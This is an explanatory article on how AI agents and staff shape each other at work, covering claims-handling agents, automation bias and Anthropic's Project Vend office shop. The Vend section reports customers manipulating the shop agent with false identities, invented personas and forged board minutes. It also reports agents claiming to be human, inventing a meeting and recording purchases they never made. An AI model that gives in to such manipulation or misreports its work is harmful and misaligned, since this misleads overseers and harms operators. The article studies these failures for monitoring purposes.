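# Monitoring workplaces where AI agents and staff influence each other

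## How AI agents and staff change each other's behaviour

Many organisations now give part of their work to AI agents. These are AI systems that use tools, such as a database search or a payment form, to pursue a goal over several steps, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot would. Employees instruct the agents, approve or reject their output and correct their mistakes, and the agents in turn alter what employees check, learn and decide. Monitoring such a workplace is harder than monitoring machines or staff separately, because a change in the behaviour of one may have started with the other.

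Since July 2025, for example, the insurer Allianz has used Project Nemo, a group of seven AI agents, to handle Australian households' claims of under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how a planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent looks after data security. Other agents check that the policy covers spoiled food, that a weather event matches the claim and that nothing points to fraud, and another calculates the amount. An audit agent then summarises these decisions, and an employee decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to the employee's review.

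A trace is the stored record of the agents' steps, tool calls and outputs on one claim. *Trace grading*, an OpenAI developer guide, defines it as the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. A trace can differ from what actually happened. The AI developer Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose trace ends with a confirmation, while the real outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

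Monitoring means collecting and examining records of what agents and people do. Oversight means monitoring with the authority and means to intervene. For example, an analyst who reads a weekly report on Nemo monitors it, while the claims handler who can refuse a payment oversees it.

Handlers and agents form a coupled work system when each side's behaviour depends on what the other did earlier. It takes little to produce one. Suppose a handler finds that the fraud agent raises too many false alarms and instructs it to ignore one warning sign. The agent now flags fewer claims. Handlers who see few flags come to expect few, and they look less hard for fraud themselves. That chain of influence runs from staff to agent and back to staff, and a chain that returns to its starting point is a feedback loop. (The episode is invented; Allianz reports nothing of the kind.)

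### The channels of influence

Agents influence staff most directly through recommendations. Nemo's handler receives a summary and a proposed amount before forming a view of the claim. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before making their own.

Someone who supervises an agent closely has to follow its plans, tool calls, reasoning text and exchanges with other components, which the agent generates faster than anyone can read. The agent may also ask for permission repeatedly. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Nemo's design spares the handler this reading by providing a summary, but the handler then depends on one agent's account of what the other six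 did. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that agents' reports on their own work sometimes conceal failures.

When an agent is nearly always right, its reviewer has little reason to check its work closely and starts paying less attention, even though nobody decided that they should.

Staff also shape agents through instructions and through approvals, which determine what the agents may do. Corrections can last much longer than the case that prompted them, because many agents keep a memory, a store of notes used in later sessions. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) observes that whatever an agent system stores in memory can become its lasting picture of the facts, and warns that shared memory may make errors persist. One claims handler's mistaken correction could therefore affect every similar claim that follows. Developers can also use records of what staff accepted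 and changed to train the next version of the model.

*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on work with AI, describes how AI systems learn from employees' expertise through further training, while employees learn from patterns the systems explain to them. Most firms in the literature it covers only correct individual AI errors and do not redesign how people and AI work together. If that is right, much of the influence staff have on agents probably comes through small, unplanned fixes, which are easy to lose track of.

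Staff also influence each other through the agent. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case from software development. An agent wrongly links a minor change in a program's appearance to an unrelated problem report, and the programmer approves the link without checking it. Other agents then write faulty summaries from the wrong context, and another picks reviewers with the wrong expertise. The programmer's hasty approval has determined who reviews the change and what they read first, though the programmer may never have spoken to them.

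Monitoring can itself change how staff and AI agents behave. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda, cites evidence that AI assistants which turn into "digital overseers" raise workers' stress and reduce their sense of autonomy. Monitoring also affects agents, because managers who read their traces respond by changing their instructions and permissions. The agenda also cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem on "test awareness" in AI models, a possible counterpart to the way people behave differently when observed. Records made under close monitoring may therefore be a poor guide to what agents or people do without it.

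### Minutes, weeks and months

These influences work at different speeds. Within a session, an agent and a person adjust to each other in minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for programming. On the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Each answer then steers the next stretch of work. Anthropic concludes that model, user and product together construct the autonomy an agent has in practice, so tests before release cannot fully reveal it. (Claude itself classified the sessions, so the figures carry whatever errors it makes.)

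Changes that last over weeks are stored in memory and settings. Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent act without asking a person to confirm each step. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Users can give the agent this extra freedom without any change to the model. Trust is one explanation, but the product asks for manual approval by default, so some of the increase is only people setting it up the way they prefer. The people who persist for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Habits have plenty of time to form, since Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week in a separate analysis. A design proposal from a year earlier, *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (2025), describes a memory that agents and users would share across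 sessions and tools, and adds that users adapt as the systems do.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a loop in which developers train AI on data that people generate, the AI affects how people behave, and their behaviour shapes the next dataset. At work, this loop often extends beyond one company. The deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work, may send feedback to the company that built the model, but retraining takes months, so the changed model arrives much later. By then, the employees whose decisions went into the data may have moved on, and the model's new behaviour will look like the vendor's doing.

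A trace covers only one task, which limits what it can show about the slower loops. It can show a handler interrupting an agent this morning, but explaining why the agent behaved differently from last month also requires a record of which memory, settings and model version were in use on each occasion.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits the term to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who distinguished two kinds of error. A claims handler makes a commission error by replacing a correct judgement with the agent's incorrect one, for instance by paying a claim that had looked doubtful. The handler makes an omission error by missing a problem because they relied on the agent to flag it and it did not.

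*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people followed automated flight advice they would not have reached themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Evidence on current AI is similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected the errors less often when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

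The finding about effort matters in practice because offices decide how much work it takes to disagree. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* explains that the company sends likely rejections of Australian food-spoilage claims to experienced handlers and trains staff to challenge the AI's recommendations. This protects customers from wrongful refusals. Wrongful payments presumably get less scrutiny, which may be sensible at these amounts but would be unwise for larger claims.

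Explanations from the AI do not reliably reduce over-reliance. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, they can increase it, and they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation does help, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred and placed more trust in designs without this step. A deployer that chooses its review screen by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with one on which staff catch fewer errors. The degree of over-reliance also varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a laboratory figure is no substitute for a measurement in the office concerned.

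### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automation bias concerns a person who could have caught the error, whereas Bainbridge argued that automation gradually removes the ability to catch it. Writing mainly about process plants, Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can specify and leave people with the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

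Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual, and they don't know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who steps in during an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

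Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Every approval an office stores today has a similar weakness, because it shows that someone clicked but gives little evidence of whether they read what they were approving. A deeper problem arises when a computer is used because it decides faster or better than a person. The overseer then cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

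Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The same could happen in a claims office. Handlers who assessed thousands of claims by hand can recognise an unusual one, whereas a recruit who has only read an agent's summaries may never learn to. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. One suggested remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

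Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to AI agents too, though they call the evidence "emerging", and much of it concerns chatbots and older automation. A doubtful refrigerator claim can wait an hour, unlike a failing reactor, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The Claude Code data also fit poorly with a simple decline. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But software is a favourable case, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. The loss of practice should matter more where checking an answer takes the same expertise as producing it.

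### What a one-sided monitor misses

Suppose that an insurer tracks its agent by counting how often handlers overrule it. The count depends on how many recommendations are wrong and on the handlers' scrutiny, the probability that a reviewer catches a defect that is present. If the agent makes a share *e* of wrong recommendations and scrutiny is *s*, handlers overrule a share *e* × *s* of all claims and let through *e* × (1 − *s*), assuming that they never overrule a correct recommendation. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 claims:

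| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Scrutiny | Overruled | Errors let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Later, if the agent improved | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Later, if handlers check less | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |

The insurer sees the number of overruled claims fall by half in both later situations, but the agent has improved in only one of them. In the other, the agent is unchanged and three times as many errors get past the handlers. Someone monitoring only the agent's side cannot tell the two situations apart. Allianz's management dashboards compare AI outputs with "actual claim outcomes", but the usefulness of this comparison depends on where the outcomes come from. If the outcome is just the handler's decision, a handler who approves everything makes the agent look perfect. An independent check of paid claims would not have this weakness.

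Monitoring only the employee fails in a similar way, because handling times don't show why someone's pace has changed. An employee who gets through more claims per hour may have become more skilled, have a better agent or be approving claims without reading them. A conscientious handler may slow down because the agent's summaries have got worse, and a manager without the agent's traces would blame the handler. The company that supplies the model also has only a partial view. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that seems to act alone in its data may have human review downstream that the company cannot observe.

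An organisation that wants to notice such changes therefore has to decide what to record about agents and staff together, including enough to estimate how carefully staff check the agents' work, not only how often they agree with it. Because these records show how closely named employees read, how long they hesitate and how often they are wrong, the organisation also has to decide how far it may intrude on their privacy. Someone also has to establish who is accountable when an agent makes an error and a tired handler approves it.

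## An experiment in which people and an algorithm amplified a shared bias

The claims handlers who teach their fraud agent to raise fewer alarms were an invented example, but psychologists have measured most of such a loop in the laboratory. Glickman and Sharot (2024) passed a small bias from people to an algorithm, then from the algorithm to other people, and recorded its size at each stage. Bias here means a systematic error, which leans the same way on average, while random errors tend to cancel out. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* and covers experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

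### Judging faces

Fifty people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and the participant then answered whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy expressions in known proportions, so every array had a correct answer. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points.

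Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition algorithm, on those 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. The network answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, so its bias was about 15 percentage points, five times that of the people it had learned from.

Another 50 people then worked with the network. They first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them more sad, which is practically no bias. On each of the next 300 arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. They switched in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. Their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, also became biased. These were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Participants were therefore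 learning the network's bias as well as deferring to it on individual arrays.

The original 50 participants showed most of their bias early on, answering "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block and 51.9% afterwards. The network therefore learned partly from a beginner's error that people were losing with practice, and it brought that error back in a group that had also lost it.

The experiment showed each step of the feedback loop once, but it did not close the loop, because nobody retrained the network on the last group's answers. The claim that the bias would keep growing over further rounds is therefore an inference.

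### Why the network exaggerated

To find out where the extra bias came from, Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on other sets of answers. When all the answers were correct, its bias was 1 point. When they switched 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", the network reproduced the 3-point bias without amplifying it. But when they gave it random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every array as more sad, a bias of 50 points.

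If the training answers are random, nothing in the faces predicts them. A network trained to match as many of them as possible does best by always giving the more common answer, which matches 53% of them. A system that reported a 53% probability would have kept the bias at 3 points. The bias grows when a system turns a probability slightly above 50% into a yes or no. The participants' real answers were between these extremes, since they were correct 63% of the time.

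The network therefore amplified the bias more when people were less consistent. If this holds for staff, an agent that learns from a claims team would copy a slight bias accurately where handlers treat similar claims alike, but exaggerate it where they decide borderline claims inconsistently.

### Human partners and false labels

People did not amplify the bias as the algorithm did. Fifty participants saw 100 arrays with the original participants' answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original 53.1%. The rate of "more sad" answers among 50 other people barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%, when they had these participants as partners.

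This comparison is confounded because the human partners were also much less biased than the network. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups of 50 participants and misled them about who their partner was.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the partner disagreed | "More sad" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | AI | 33% | 61.4% in the last block |
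| Network | A person | 17% | 55.3% in the last block |
| People | AI | 32% | 54.6% in the last block |
| People | A person | 11% | 51.5% on average, no significant rise |

Participants' belief about whether their partner was an AI explained most of the difference in how often they switched their answers. They switched to human answers labelled as AI almost as often as to the network's own answers. The slower learning of bias depended on both the label and the answers themselves. Participants who believed that human answers came from an AI became about as biased as the people who had given those answers, while those who knew their partners were human learned no detectable bias. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants thought the AI was better at the task, which would make learning from it reasonable. Employers may strengthen this effect if they present an agent as more expert than the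 staff.

### Accurate and biased algorithms

The same learning can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, and worked in turn with three algorithms that the researchers had programmed by hand. With an algorithm that was always correct, the participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points on average raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants gave their estimates before the algorithm's answer appeared, so they could not copy it. The effects were larger in follow-up experiments where groups of 50 each spent five blocks with one algorithm. Errors fell by 3.6 points with the accurate algorithm, and the biased one induced a bias of 5.0 points.

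Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the influence was equal by the researchers' measures. Surveying staff about whether the agent has changed their judgement would probably miss part of the harmful influence.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Fifty people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, before and after viewing these images. They chose White men 32% of the time before and 38% after, while a control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no significant change.

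### A simple model of repeated rounds

A small model can illustrate what might happen if the loop did close. It is not part of the study. Let *b* be the staff's bias, *k* the factor by which the agent multiplies it, and *p* the fraction of the gap between themselves and the agent that staff close each round. The agent's bias is *kb*, so the gap is (*k* − 1)*b*, and after one round:

next *b* = *b* × [1 + *p*(*k* − 1)]

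With *b* = 3 points, *k* = 2 and *p* = 0.3, each round multiplies the bias by 1.3, so it grows from 3 points to 3.9, 5.1 and then 6.6. If *k* is 0.8, perhaps because the developer also trains the agent on verified outcomes, the bias shrinks to 2.8, 2.7 and then 2.5. The bias grows when *k* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, while *p* affects only how fast it changes.

The face experiment implies faster growth, with *k* about 5 and *p* about 0.4 on average over the six blocks. With these values, the formula takes the bias from 3 points to 8, 20 and then 53. A bias of 53 is impossible, because someone who answers "more sad" every time has a bias of only 50. The formula leaves out saturation. As the staff's bias approaches the maximum, the agent has less room to exaggerate it, so *k* must fall towards 1.

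A bias can also level off well before the maximum. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system that its developers keep retraining on users' behaviour. Each recommendation makes the user more likely to behave as predicted. The system starts without bias, but its error grows for about 10,000 steps and then settles at roughly 0.2, in opposite directions for two groups of users.

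The model also treats *p* as fixed, though it was lower in the dot experiments, at around 0.1 to 0.2. It includes no newcomers, no differences between colleagues and no self-correction, although the original participants did correct themselves with practice. If practice and feedback remove a fraction *c* of the bias each round, the multiplier becomes 1 + *p*(*k* − 1) − *c*, and the bias grows only if *p*(*k* − 1) exceeds *c*. In the example with *k* = 2, correction would have to remove 30% of the bias every round to hold it steady.

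### Replications and language models

Glickman and Sharot replicated parts of their own work, but no other team seems to have replicated the whole chain from people to algorithm and back to people. Later studies mostly test one half of it.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) examines whether people keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. In the third experiment, 243 people diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave advice that was always wrong for one kind of sample. On those samples, people made errors 4% of the time without assistance and 35% of the time with the AI. After the researchers switched the AI off, the people it had assisted still made errors 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had never had it. The task was easy, and 81% of the assisted participants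 said they had noticed mistakes in the advice, so noticing an AI's mistakes is evidently not enough to stop people from learning them.

Another group used the same AI but first read a warning that such systems can be biased. This group's error rate was 32% with the AI and 15% afterwards. The unwarned group's rate afterwards was 24%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The test came minutes after the advice, so it did not measure how long the bias lasts.

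In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 participants chose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. In two of the four experiments, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the advice as a description based on traits the researchers had selected. Stereotypical advice increased participants' gender stereotyping. Advice against the stereotype reversed it but had a weaker influence, which suggests that *p* is smaller when an agent pulls people away from a bias than when it reinforces one. An organisation that replaces a biased agent with a corrected one should perhaps expect staff to lose the bias more slowly than they picked it up.

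Some evidence suggests that language models also exaggerate human biases, as the image network did. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and others showed a larger bias than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. However, the instructions told the model to follow its instincts when uncertain, which may have inflated the effect. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. It argues that such decisions flow back into training data and make each generation of models more biased than the last. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues, proposes a similar loop for beliefs in general. The hiring experiments support the claim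 that models pass bias to people, but they don't establish that the bias compounds from one model to the next. Developers could prevent this by filtering or rebalancing their data.

### How far this carries to workplaces

The face task had little personal importance for participants. They earned an hourly rate and a bonus of at most £2, and the arrays vanished after half a second. A claims handler has more time and more reason to be careful. But Vicente and Matute point out that employees may follow advice they disbelieve because they fear blame for contradicting it, so higher stakes could increase or reduce an algorithm's influence. They also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. That case is closer to ordinary work than any of the experiments, though a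 single case can't show how common the effect is.

Staff in a workplace also have colleagues, whereas each participant in the face task had only one partner. People who disagree can correct each other, and *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which mixed groups of people and AI systems balanced creativity and diversity better than groups of AI systems alone. But this depends on colleagues making different mistakes. If they all consult the same agent, they may start to make the same ones, and using several vendors may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

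Spiro also looked for the models' bias in forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict events and later see what happened. Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the combined forecasts had moved towards the models' answers. They had, but most of this shift was explained by movement towards the true outcome. The rest was equivalent to closing about 2% of the gap between the forecasts and the models' answers, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 7%. In the simple model, this means *p* was close to zero.

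This study is the best available evidence against a general snowball effect, but it isn't strong. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and nobody knows how many of them had consulted a language model by early 2023. The models Spiro tested are newer than the forecasts, so their biases may differ from those of the version of ChatGPT available at the time.

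Few offices get feedback as clear as a forecast whose outcome is known. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. An insurer may hear from customers whose claims it wrongly refuses, but rarely from those it wrongly pays. Staff and agent could therefore correct a shared tendency to refuse too many claims but let a shared tendency to pay too many grow. The insurer would notice that growth only if it measured drift against cases that staff had decided without the agent.

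## An office shop run by an AI agent, with staff as customers

In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, each participant dealt with a single partner, but an agent in an office usually deals with many people, and what one person tells the agent can change what the next person gets from it. This happened in Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop for Anthropic's staff.

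### The shop

The shop opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the June 2025 report on the first phase, describes a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad that customers used to pay. The shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company nicknamed Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It started with $1,000, according to *AI Runs the Store*, an article in the AI Central newsletter.

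The agent decided what to stock and when to reorder. It could search the web, change the prices on the iPad and email Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Andon also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. Staff messaged the agent on Slack. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so the agent kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow.

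### From a joke to a product line

One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small, surprisingly heavy block of metal. Others then ordered what the agent came to call "specialty metal items". The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and often sold them at a loss. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to the agent buying a large number of metal cubes and pricing them below what it had paid.

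Another employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual goods. The agent adopted the idea and announced a "Custom Concierge" service to the staff on Slack, so other employees learned that they could ask for such goods too. A joke and a suggestion had changed what the snack shop stocked, though nobody had decided that it should sell metal.

It is unclear how much the announcement mattered. Anthropic says the first request started the trend but gives no dates or order counts. Some employees may have bought cubes because their colleagues had them, regardless of what the agent said.

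### Discount codes

The effect of the agent's answers on staff is easier to see with discounts. In an Anthropic video transcribed by Learning Library, an employee describes posing as a "preeminent legal influencer" and persuading the agent to create a discount code for followers. Someone used the code on an expensive purchase, and the agent rewarded the employee with a free tungsten cube. This set off "a bit of a run", as other employees claimed to be influencers too or invented other reasons for a coupon. Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* adds that the agent often gave items away after someone complained that a colleague had a code and they did not.

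One employee instead asked why the agent offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent accepted the point and, after some discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and also reports problems with its memory. Either could explain why the discounts returned. An inspector who checked the agent only on the day of the announcement would have thought the problem was solved.

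### A thousand credits for a thousand dollars

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a more extreme case, from one of seven machines the company ran in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The report does not name the office and changes the customers' names. A customer asked the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, to put a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent then announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1.

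"Mark" found nothing he wanted in stock and asked whether he could buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. "Ben" then asked to buy 1,000 of those $50 credits for $1,000. At first the agent understood this as $1,000 of credit, but Ben told it to do the maths correctly and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. Throughout, it rated Ben 10 out of 10 for both trust and business.

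Ben could make his request only because of what the agent had told Mark, and the scores came from another customer. A person reading only Ben's messages would see an absurd deal but not what had made it possible. Eventually someone questioned the promotion's finances, and the agent asked Andon for guidance and cancelled the Happy Hour orders. Andon finds that such reminders, from its employees or from well-meaning customers, help keep an agent on track, so the customers were part of the oversight as well as the source of the trouble.

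### The second phase

The net worth of the shop at Anthropic fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in the first phase, according to AI Central. In August 2025, Andon reported total sales of more than $14,000 across its seven machines, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit.

Anthropic's December report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. By then the agent also ran a second machine in San Francisco and shops in the New York and London offices.

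Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also enabled the agent to see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made the agent research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise and made a profit on some tungsten cubes. A person still had to approve purchases. Because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, readers cannot tell from the results how much each change contributed.

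The least successful addition was a supervising agent, "Seymour Cash", which set sales targets and ruled on the shopkeeper's financial requests. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, so a manager who tracked only discounts would have wrongly thought it strict.

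Anthropic suggests the shop may have made money despite its supervisor, an agent called Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". A second agent is a poor check on the first if both tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why discounts fell

Anthropic mentions that staff had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which makes the fall in discounts hard to interpret. As an invented example, suppose staff used to ask for 100 discounts a week and received 50, but now receive only 10. The agent may have become stricter and granted 10 of the same 100 requests, or staff may now make only 20 requests and still have half of them granted. Anthropic could have counted the requests in the Slack messages, but its report gives only the fall in discounts.

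In November 2025, Anthropic tested both versions of the shop with customers who had not lost interest, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima, the first version kept to its rules while a handful of people were writing to it, but did so less reliably after nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One journalist persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day when everything was free. A colleague then accused the agent of breaking an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent set every price to zero, and by then it had lost more than $1,000.

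The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour, refused price cuts for a while. Then the first journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon thought the growing number of messages might have made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals. The journalists were trying to break the shop, so their success is weak evidence about ordinary trade. But it suggests that some of the improvement at Anthropic came from customers who had stopped trying to break the shop there.

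### What the messages revealed

Slack stored requests and replies, so someone could later reconstruct how a customer obtained a discount. In summer 2025, Andon's employees could still read almost every customer exchange. They could not also read all the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, so they had other language models do some of the reading. Some of these models read short, overlapping stretches of messages as they arrived and reported obvious problems. These models often lacked the context to tell whether an agent's statement was true, so Andon periodically exported the history and had another model search much longer stretches.

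Both searches looked for misbehaviour by the agent, but the surge in requests for discount codes also involved a change in the customers' behaviour. Each message looks unremarkable on its own, because an employee asks for a discount and gets it. The pattern appears only when someone sorts all employees' requests by date and sees that more people are asking and that they cite earlier concessions. The agent's announcements and notes belong in the same timeline, since they may have prompted later requests. Neither company describes compiling such a timeline routinely.

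Linking messages in this way depends on knowing who wrote them. Andon's agents once saw only Slack users' display names. People exploited this by copying an Andon employee's profile, and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The purchase failed because a person had to approve it. If the log had also identified people by display name, it would have attributed their request to the employee they impersonated.

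One person can also create the appearance of broad support. While staff at Anthropic were voting on a name for the supervising agent, an employee told Claudius that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. When the employee asked to change the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. The project's human overseers had to take the post back. A tally of the claimed votes would not have shown that they all came from one message.

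The agents' notes are even less reliable as a record of events. In the first phase, Claudius spent a night and a morning claiming to be human, and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports a similar problem with a later Andon agent, which took orders from about 25 journalists at *Fortune*. It lost track of several requests and recorded purchases it had not made. Such notes are still worth keeping, because the agent may act on them later, but someone has to compare them with payments and deliveries.

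### Testers and ordinary customers

Many of the customers were testing the agent. Anthropic's staff tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could write to it, and Andon reports that each of its sites gets several such attempts on most days. Other customers wanted to buy something. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, the agent quickly found two suppliers. By the second phase it handled good-faith orders much better, but determined testers could still fool it, so an average over both groups would not accurately describe either one.

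The messages alone do not always show whether a customer is testing the agent or shopping. The first request for a tungsten cube was a joke, but it led to real orders. Someone else offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. The agent promised only to keep the request in mind. That customer could have been homesick or curious about what the agent would do. A company can ask testers to declare themselves or give them marked accounts, which would help identify deliberate tests but not half-serious requests. The agent's answers to testers also affect other customers, because a discount that a tester gets for fun gives the next customer a reason to ask for one.

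Testers can also catch agents' mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The mistake was caught because a colleague who knew about the law happened to see the conversation. If the engineer had been talking to the agent privately, it might have gone unnoticed.

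Most workplaces have fewer people who know how to manipulate a language model, so they may see fewer attempts. But staff at Anthropic stood to gain only a few snacks and cubes, and they talked openly about what had worked. A salesperson whose bonus depends on an agent approving a price cut would have more reason to persist and to keep their methods secret.

### Newer agents

The models in these shops are now old, and their successors may fail differently. Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", though he was describing his own project. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop Andon has since opened in San Francisco, where a Claude-based agent manages two human employees. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*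 (2026) points to a report that this shop is losing money fast.

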